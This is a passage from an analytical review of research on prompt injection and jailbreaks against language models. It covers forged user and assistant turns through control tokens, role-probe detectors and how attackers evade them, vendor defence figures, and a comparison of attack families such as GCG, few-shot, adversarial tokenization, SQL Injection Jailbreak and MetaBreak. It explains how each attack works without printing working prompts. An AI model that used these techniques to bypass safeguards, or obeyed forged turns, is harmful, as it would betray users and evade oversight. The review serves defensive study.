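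Edelman and colleagues didn't train a copy on both kinds at once, though a developer would probably try that. They accept that such training may help future models overcome these particular attacks, but they expect more sophisticated forgeries to remain a problem. The experiment also doesn't show whether either copy would be safer as an agent. Both learned to answer a question about who wrote something, and a model might answer correctly but still act on the forged request.

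### Comparing the model's guess with the true role

The server assembles the conversation, so it has a record of each message's true role. If it could also detect which role the model assigns to each message, it could flag any mismatch. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a given passage. In their answers, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B misattributed part of a tool result exactly when that part came from a successful injection. But asking about every passage takes a lot of computing, and the check is easy to evade. An attacker who expected it could cut its detection rate from 100 per cent to zero on Gemma and to 25 per cent on Qwen.

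They then turned to role probes, the simple classifiers that Ye and colleagues had used to study how models represent the speaker. Ye and colleagues had left open whether such probes could serve as detectors. The version by Edelman and colleagues reads the model's activations at each token and estimates whether the model treats that token as tool output. The score of a tool result $m$ is

$$s(m) = \max_{j \in m}\,(w \cdot h_j + c)$$

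Here $h_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$ from every layer, and $w$ and $c$ are the probe's learned parameters. A higher score means the token's activations look less like those of tool output. If a tool result contains a note about a delivery followed by a forged user turn, the score should be low throughout the note and jump at the forged turn. The server raises an alarm when the highest score in the message passes a threshold. Using the highest score instead of the average prevents harmless text around an injection from diluting the signal.

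Edelman and colleagues trained probes on conversations that used the model's genuine markers but filled the messages with random tokens, so that the content gave no clue to who was speaking. The conversations contained no injections. Probes trained on this data worked better than those trained on anything else they tried. Unlike the earlier probes, these were trained on whole conversations instead of single messages, and the researchers credit this change with making them reliable enough to use as detectors.

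They compared the role probes with three alternatives on the same two models. The first was a probe closely modelled on those of Ye and colleagues, chosen for each model as the best of more than 100 configurations. The other two were classifiers trained to tell injected tool results from clean ones, one using only misleading content and the other using fake markers as well. The comparison covered false-positive rates from 0 to 1 per cent, where at most one clean result in a hundred sets off an alarm. A detector for agents has to work in this range because an agent may read a great many harmless tool results.

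The role probes performed best. At the strictest setting, they detected more than 99 per cent of the injections with no false alarms. They also caught every injection designed to evade the direct question. The classifier trained only on misleading content did worse than the one also trained on fake markers, though both training sets contained injections much like those in the test.

This is a strong result, but the conditions favoured the role probes. The test included only injections that had worked on the model at least once in eight attempts, and in these cases the model's internal representation of the text's role is likely to be wrong. The researchers left out the rest because an injection that never works can do no harm. Each role probe also learned from 86,650 conversations, compared with 800 for each classifier, so part of its advantage may come from having more data. Even so, random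 conversations are much easier to produce than realistic injections, which have to be written. The clean data consisted of about 2,150 runs and conversations, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. Edelman and colleagues report no test against an attacker who searches for text that fools the model without setting off the probe.

Better training can't make role probes catch an injection that impersonates nobody, because the probes detect only a model's mistakes about who is speaking. For example, a model might follow a web page's advice to forward an email while correctly treating the page as tool output. The probes would also miss a user who persuades a model without posing as anyone else. These particular probes separate tool output from everything else but don't distinguish users from the assistant, so catching a fake assistant turn in a user's message would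 require another probe. Only someone with access to the model's activations can use role probes.

A detector could in principle lead to a repair. *Steering Role Confusion*, a small project from July 2026, directly changed models' internal representation of roles, and this changed how readily they followed injections. The result is evidence that the representation influences behaviour, which the experiments by Ye and colleagues had left open. The project suggests weakening the "user" signal wherever it is suspiciously strong inside a tool result, but leaves this for future work. It had not yet found an equivalent signal for the style of a model's reasoning.

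### Defences in Claude and GPT models

Anthropic already uses probes, though apparently for a different purpose. According to its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, probes in many of its products screen tool results for anything resembling an injected instruction before the model can respond to them. This would include injections that don't impersonate anyone. In some products, a setting called auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

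The card reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that improves through practice. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, the probes lowered the attack success rate on Opus 5 with reasoning on from 0.56 to 0.18 per cent. On the older Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent. On Claude Mythos 5 it fell only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.41 per cent, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11. The probes helped less when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, where the rate on Opus 4.8 fell only from 7.14 to 5.11 per cent and the changes on Opus 5 were too small to mean much. In 129 browser scenarios, auto mode reduced successful attacks on Opus 5 from 3.70 per cent to none, but the card doesn't show how much of this was due to the probes.

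These low rates seem to conflict with the finding that Opus 5 treated a forged user almost exactly like a real one, but the tests measure different things. Anthropic's attackers try to cause harm, and Opus 5 refuses many harmful tasks no matter who requests them. Edelman and colleagues used a more permissive setup, and many of their tasks were things a user might well want. In their simpler test, where Opus 5 obeyed every forged request, the attacker's task affected security in about a third of the possible pairings, for example by sending money to an outside account. So the model's caution can fail when a harmful request looks routine. The card's section on prompt injection gives no separate results for forged roles, so its figures don't show how well Anthropic's probes catch them.

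OpenAI has trained its models on at least one kind of forged role. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, and rewarded it for getting other models to violate higher-priority instructions. It then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6, which comprises the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). One attack, Fake Chain-of-Thought, is related, judging by its name, to the imitated reasoning that Ye and colleagues had published in March. The fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-27B showed that success against one kind of forgery is weak evidence of success against others.

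In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, attacks succeeded in 3.77 per cent of attempts on Sol, 3.32 per cent on Terra and 2.94 per cent on Luna. Anthropic tested the same models on a benchmark it had helped build with the security company Gray Swan, government institutes and other developers, and found the opposite order of vulnerability. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.0 per cent chance of success on Sol, 30.4 per cent on Terra and 43.9 per cent on Luna, compared with 2.0 per cent on Anthropic's own Opus 5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but the conflicting rankings are a good reason not to rely on any single developer's figures.

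OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, new training techniques made it much more robust to jailbreaks than Sol, including over longer tasks. That claim is about jailbreaks in general, so outside researchers would have to repeat the forged-user test on Astra to find out whether it recognizes its user any better.

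## How control-token attacks relate to other jailbreaks

Jailbreaks change different parts of what a model receives, and a fix for one part may do nothing for another. Control-token attacks mostly change the labels that identify the speaker, while many other jailbreaks leave those labels intact and manipulate the request or the reply. Developers nevertheless often report resistance to jailbreaks as a single property.

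### Six things an attacker can change

The most familiar jailbreaks rely on persuasion. The attacker gives a respectable reason for a request or invents a character who would answer it. In persuasive adversarial prompting (PAP), a language model rewrites the request to make it more persuasive. A harmless example would ask for the sum of 2 and 2 on behalf of a researcher who studies arithmetic. GPTFuzzer automatically mutates jailbreak prompts until it finds some that succeed.

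In a GCG attack, the attacker appends a string to the request that is usually unreadable and makes no argument. GCG finds the string using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, and tries to make a chosen affirmative opening to the reply as likely as possible. Hua and Wei (2025), in *Self-Instruct Few-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that GCG's success depends heavily on which opening it targets. They sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2 and sampled 16 replies to each. GCG got at least one harmful reply for 42 per cent of the requests with its usual target, but for only 20 per cent with a different one.

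A few-shot jailbreak places the real request after invented exchanges in which an assistant answers similar requests. It exploits language models' ability to pick up a task from examples in their input. Many-shot jailbreaks use the same idea with far more examples.

The table compares these families with prefill, control tokens and attacks on the segmentation of ordinary words.

| What changes | Access needed | What it exploits | Repair |
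|---|---|---|---|
| Argument (persuasion, role-play) | chat window | models judge a request partly by its stated purpose | refusal training on reworded requests |
| Wording (GCG) | weights for the search, then a chat window | some strings make an affirmative opening likely | filters for improbable text; safety training beyond the first tokens |
| Examples (few-shot, many-shot) | chat window or role fields | models copy patterns in their input | role embeddings, in one small test |
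| Segmentation of ordinary words | token ids, and weights for the search | safety training uses one way of dividing words | accepting only text and tokenizing it on the server |
| Opening of the reply (prefill) | prefill or raw completion API | many refusals depend on the first few tokens | rejecting prefills; safety training beyond the first tokens |
| Speaker's identity (control tokens) | text in a message or tool result, or role fields | text gets the authority of its apparent speaker | separate encoder for messages; history kept by the provider; training on forged turns |

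None of these repairs is complete. Tokenizer repairs can't help at all against persuasion, which consists of ordinary text in the correct turn.

### The same word in different pieces

A tokenizer normally divides a given text in only one way, although its vocabulary allows many others. Llama-3's tokenizer cuts "penguin" into "p" and "enguin", but "peng" and "uin" would spell the same word. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) found that models still understood much of the text when given these alternative sequences. On a 15-question quiz, accuracy fell gradually as the division moved further from the standard one.

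The attack searches for a way of splitting a harmful request into tokens that makes the reply the attacker wants likely. Each answer received a score from 0 to 1, where a high score means a relevant answer without a refusal. On AdvBench, the average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 on Llama-3, from 0.020 to 0.150 on Gemma-2 and from 0.015 to 0.214 on OLMo-2.

As in the same-bytes experiment, the characters stay the same and only the token ids change. But all the ids here belong to ordinary tokens, so they don't begin or end a turn or change who appears to be speaking. The attack is also harder to deliver, because the attacker needs an interface that accepts token ids; a person who types a message can't choose how the server divides it into tokens.

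A user typing in a chat window can get a related effect by slightly changing a word's spelling, which makes the tokenizer break the word into unfamiliar pieces. Li, Wu and Liu (2026) tested this on five models in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*. The changed spellings made the models drop the first token of a refusal for 80 to 100 per cent of the requests the models had previously refused, but only 48 per cent of those replies were harmful. The researchers found no deliberately fragmented prompts among 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets. They also trained 55 versions of the models and found that preference training did not reliably fix the problem.

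### SQL Injection Jailbreak

*SQL Injection Jailbreak* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts an attack on databases. An attacker can sometimes type a comment symbol to make a database ignore the rest of the programmer's command. In a chat, the attacker wants the model to ignore the real assistant marker, which the platform adds after the user's message. The user's message therefore contains a copy of that marker, an affirmative opening, and a statement that prepares the model to treat the real marker as part of an answer already under way. This is another way around the second assistant marker, which hampered earlier forged replies.

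GPT-4o-mini judged the attack successful for 92.9 to 98.5 per cent of AdvBench requests on five open-weight models, with up to seven attempts per request. The copied marker need not be a control token. Vicuna's, for example, is plain text. The researchers used a similar plain-text label from DeepSeek's template against ByteDance's closed Doubao models, and more than 90 per cent of the responses contained no refusal phrase.

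Zhao and colleagues also tested the attack with parts of it removed, using 50 requests. The table shows the percentage of responses without a refusal phrase.

| Model | Full attack | Without the affirmative opening | Without the statement and its copied marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama-2 7B | 100 | 0 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100 | 28 | 94 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
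| DeepSeek 7B | 100 | 90 | 100 |

Removing the opening weakened the attack by 36.8 points on average, while removing the statement with its marker weakened it by 6.8. Most of that difference comes from the two Llama models, since neither change had much effect on the other three. The 6.8 points may also understate the marker's role, because the opening usually contained further copies of the marker, and the paper does not make clear whether these stayed in when the statement was removed.

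The researchers' own defence adds a reminder to behave responsibly and a random string after the user's text, which separates the forged opening from the real marker. It reduced the attack's success rate to 0 per cent on Llama-2 and 2 per cent on Llama-3.1, but left it at 92 per cent or more on the other three models. The attack worked about as well on those three without the marker statement, so there was little reason to expect that disrupting the imitated structure would help much.

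This attack belongs with forged turns if those are defined as text that imitates the template. The version for Vicuna uses no reserved id, so it would not qualify under a definition that requires one, and repairing the tokenizer would not stop it.

### Template tokens in few-shot examples

Zheng and colleagues made few-shot jailbreaks more efficient by inserting template tokens into the examples. Hua and Wei noticed that the same tokens end the real prompt, and that they always came just before the intended first word of the reply. The examples therefore teach the model which word follows this assistant marker. In a harmless version, every example would put the marker before "The sum", and the model would probably begin its own reply that way too.

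To test the pattern's effect separately from that of the examples, they repeated the marker and the wanted word eight times after the request. Without examples, at least one of 16 replies was harmful for 80 per cent of the requests to Llama-3, but for only 4 per cent of those to Llama-2. With eight examples added, the rates were 94 and 90 per cent. The share of individual replies that were harmful was much lower, at 30.8 per cent on Llama-3 and 36.1 per cent on Llama-2. Llama-2 sometimes wrote the wanted word and then refused.

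The inserted control tokens cue a particular word, and they can work without making the model treat the text as coming from another speaker. On Llama-2, nearly all of the attack's success required few-shot examples as well as the tokens. It is therefore a few-shot attack that uses control tokens, and how much the tokens contribute depends on the model.

### End-of-sequence tokens

An end-of-sequence token marks the end of a text. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) reported that adding a few of these tokens to a harmful request can get a model to answer it. The tokens don't indicate who is speaking or contain any words of agreement. The researchers tested 12 models and found that the tokens also made four other jailbreaks more effective, including GCG and GPTFuzzer.

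To explain this, they compared 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differed in only a few words. In the safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, the internal representations of harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups, while in the base models they were mixed. Adding end-of-sequence tokens moved the representations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones, clearly in Llama-2 and less clearly in Gemma. The added tokens also received little attention weight, which could be why the model still processed the question correctly.

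The evidence for this shift is mostly two-dimensional plots of the models' activations. The plots show that the representation changes along with the model's behaviour, but not that the change causes the jailbreak. The tokens' position may also matter as much as their meaning, because they sit between the request and the reply, where a single extra space was enough to weaken some models' refusals.

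Yet this is literally a control-token attack. A server that encodes typed markers as ordinary text should keep out the reserved ids the attack needs, even though Yu and colleagues proposed an explanation for it other than forged identity. If the family includes every attack that needs a reserved id, it must therefore include some that don't forge a speaker.

### Results of combined attacks

Jiang and colleagues combined ChatBug's two departures from the template with three existing jailbreaks on Llama-2. One of them, ArtPrompt, replaces sensitive words with pictures made of keyboard characters. The table gives percentages, based on the moderator model's scoring in every row except the last.

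| Jailbreak | Alone | No template | Fixed opening | Opening that restates the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.0 | 12.7 | 36.4 | 20.8 |
| GCG | 32.9 | 51.2 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| GPTFuzzer | 7.3 | 83.3 | 24.0 | 41.7 |
| ArtPrompt | 5.8 | 94.0 | 15.8 | 67.7 |
| ArtPrompt, by missing refusals | 73.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.5 |

ArtPrompt alone had a success rate of 73.1 per cent when measured by the list of refusal phrases, by far the highest of the three jailbreaks, but only 5.8 per cent by the moderator's score, the lowest of the three. Llama-2 probably failed to decode many of the pictures and wrote something harmless that contained no refusal.

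The scoring rule can determine whether combining jailbreaks appears to raise or lower their success. Adding an opening that restates the request lowered ArtPrompt's success by 11.6 points under one rule and raised it by 61.9 points under the other. A ranking of jailbreak families compiled from papers that use different scoring rules is therefore of very little use.

Zhu and colleagues added MetaBreak to PAP and GPTFuzzer. The last column shows the attack that locally forces the model to begin its reply affirmatively. All figures are percentage success rates.

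| Model | PAP | PAP with MetaBreak | GPTFuzzer | GPTFuzzer with MetaBreak | MetaBreak alone | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 60.9 | 85.0 | 67.7 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 86.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 71.1 | 83.4 | 62.5 | 83.4 | 45.2 | 55.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 42.0 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 45.5 | 54.8 |
| Phi-4 | 53.0 | 86.8 | 33.9 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 68.6 |
| Average | 56.8 | 81.1 | 61.6 | 81.8 | 62.0 | 66.3 |

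Adding MetaBreak raised PAP's average success rate by 24.3 points and GPTFuzzer's by 20.2. But combining the methods did not always improve on MetaBreak alone. On Llama-3.3, MetaBreak worked better by itself than with either method, and on Phi-4, GPTFuzzer added nothing to it. Across seven live services, adding MetaBreak raised the average from 51.6 to 74.8 per cent for PAP and from 43.5 to 66.8 per cent for GPTFuzzer, but on Llama-3.1 405B both combinations again did worse than MetaBreak alone, which succeeded 94.1 per cent of the time.

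Geh and colleagues got even less regular results with adversarial tokenization. On AdvBench, combining it with GCG lowered its score on Llama-3 from 0.275 to 0.113. On OLMo-2, it scored 0.214 and AutoDAN, another automated search for jailbreak prompts, scored 0.239, but the two together scored 0.670. Combining adversarial tokenization with another attack can evidently either raise or lower its score.

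### Do the gains show separate mechanisms?

Zhu and colleagues call MetaBreak's strategy fundamentally different from prompt engineering and take the gains as a sign that the two are complementary. But an attacker could also try each method separately and keep whichever answer succeeds. If successes were independent, the expected rate would be

$$1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates of the two methods. Averaged over the four models, this gives 83 per cent for MetaBreak with PAP and 86 per cent with GPTFuzzer, slightly more than the combined prompts achieved. The true figure for separate attempts is probably lower, because both methods are likely to succeed on the easier requests. Even so, the combined prompts show no clear advantage over simply trying both.

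A larger gain, such as GPTFuzzer's jump from 7.3 to 83.3 per cent without the template, doesn't require separate mechanisms either. Both changes might just make an affirmative opening more likely, as dropping the template did in ChatBug's own tests. Suppose that each change multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. Llama-2 gave no harmful answers to plain requests, so assume a rate of 1 in 500. With $o_0$, $o_1$ and $o_2$ as the odds for a plain request, GPTFuzzer and a missing template, the combined odds are

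$$\frac{o_1\, o_2}{o_0} \approx \frac{0.079 \times 0.145}{0.002} \approx 5.7$$

This corresponds to a success rate of about 85 per cent. The prediction depends heavily on the assumed baseline, and drops to 53 per cent if the baseline is 1 in 100. The calculation shows only that two weak pushes in the same direction can together produce a very large effect.

The ChatBug experiments in which the attacker supplies the opening of the model's reply are a better test. A jailbreak that works only by making that opening more likely should add nothing once the attacker has written it. Yet GCG, whose search aims to produce this kind of opening, raised the success rate from 36.4 to 68.3 per cent with the fixed opening and from 20.8 to 68.3 per cent with the restating opening. GPTFuzzer and ArtPrompt also raised the restating opening's success rate considerably. All three must therefore also affect what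 the model writes after the opening.

GPTFuzzer and ArtPrompt made the fixed opening less effective, perhaps because a generic phrase doesn't fit the replies these prompts ask for. Both worked much better without a template than with either supplied opening. This suggests that removing the template does more than encourage a similar opening, since that effect alone shouldn't beat an opening that is already in place.

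The few-shot results on Llama-2 suggest the same. When Hua and Wei supplied the desired first word and gave no examples, 9.3 per cent of the replies were harmful, compared with 36.1 per cent when they gave examples but didn't supply the word. Replies in the second test could be twice as long, which left more room for harm, but the examples probably did more than produce the right first word. On Llama-3, supplying the word led to more harmful replies (56.1 per cent) than giving examples (30.8 per cent).

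The MetaBreak figures seem to offer further support, since both combinations exceeded the forced opening's 66.3 per cent, but this comparison depends on the judge's accuracy. In the manual check, 40 per cent of PAP's labelled successes were not real, often because the rewritten request had become less harmful than the original. Correcting for the judge's errors lowers PAP's average from 56.8 to about 34 per cent and GPTFuzzer's from 61.6 to about 52. The researchers did not check the combined attacks by hand. GPTFuzzer on Gemma-2 is more convincing because its corrected rate of about 67 per cent is still above the forced opening's 54.8 per cent.

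Control-token attacks and other jailbreaks seem to work through overlapping mechanisms. Many of these attacks make the model more likely to begin with an affirmative response, but most of them also change how it continues. If two attacks work better together than alone, that doesn't prove their mechanisms are independent.

### A family of its own or a means of delivery

The case for treating control-token attacks as a separate family is that the markers have an effect of their own. Zhu and colleagues found that without its control tokens, MetaBreak did hardly better than plain requests, and the same-bytes experiment isolated an effect of the reserved ids on most models. Forged turns in tool output also worked without an affirmative opening, and often there was no refusal to overcome. Defenses differ too, since a server can block typed reserved ids completely but has no comparable guarantee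 against persuasion.

On the other view, a control token is only a means of delivering something else. A forged assistant turn delivers a prefill, and a forged user turn delivers an impersonation. Zhou and colleagues describe using special tokens to separate the user's prompt from the model's output, which is what a prefill interface does openly. MetaBreak reports results close to those of forcing the response's opening directly, which it treats as the theoretical upper limit for such attacks. Attackers can also get the same effects without typing control tokens. Callers can use role fields, Vicuna accepts a plain-text label, and imitated reasoning needs no markers.

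The second view explains more of the results on forged turns, including why attackers can recover so much of their success after a tokenizer repair. It also clarifies which repairs to test together, since a developer who blocks prefills but accepts invented assistant turns leaves attackers another way to get a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues use a much wider category and attribute the success of GCG to ChatBug too. That seems too broad, because GCG leaves the template intact and gets the model to write the opening itself.

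Omitting the chat template or adding end-of-sequence tokens is neither prefill nor impersonation, since it supplies no part of the reply and impersonates nobody. Both attacks change the tokens between the request and the reply, where several studies locate an important part of the refusal mechanism. They would need their own category even if every forged turn counted as one or the other.
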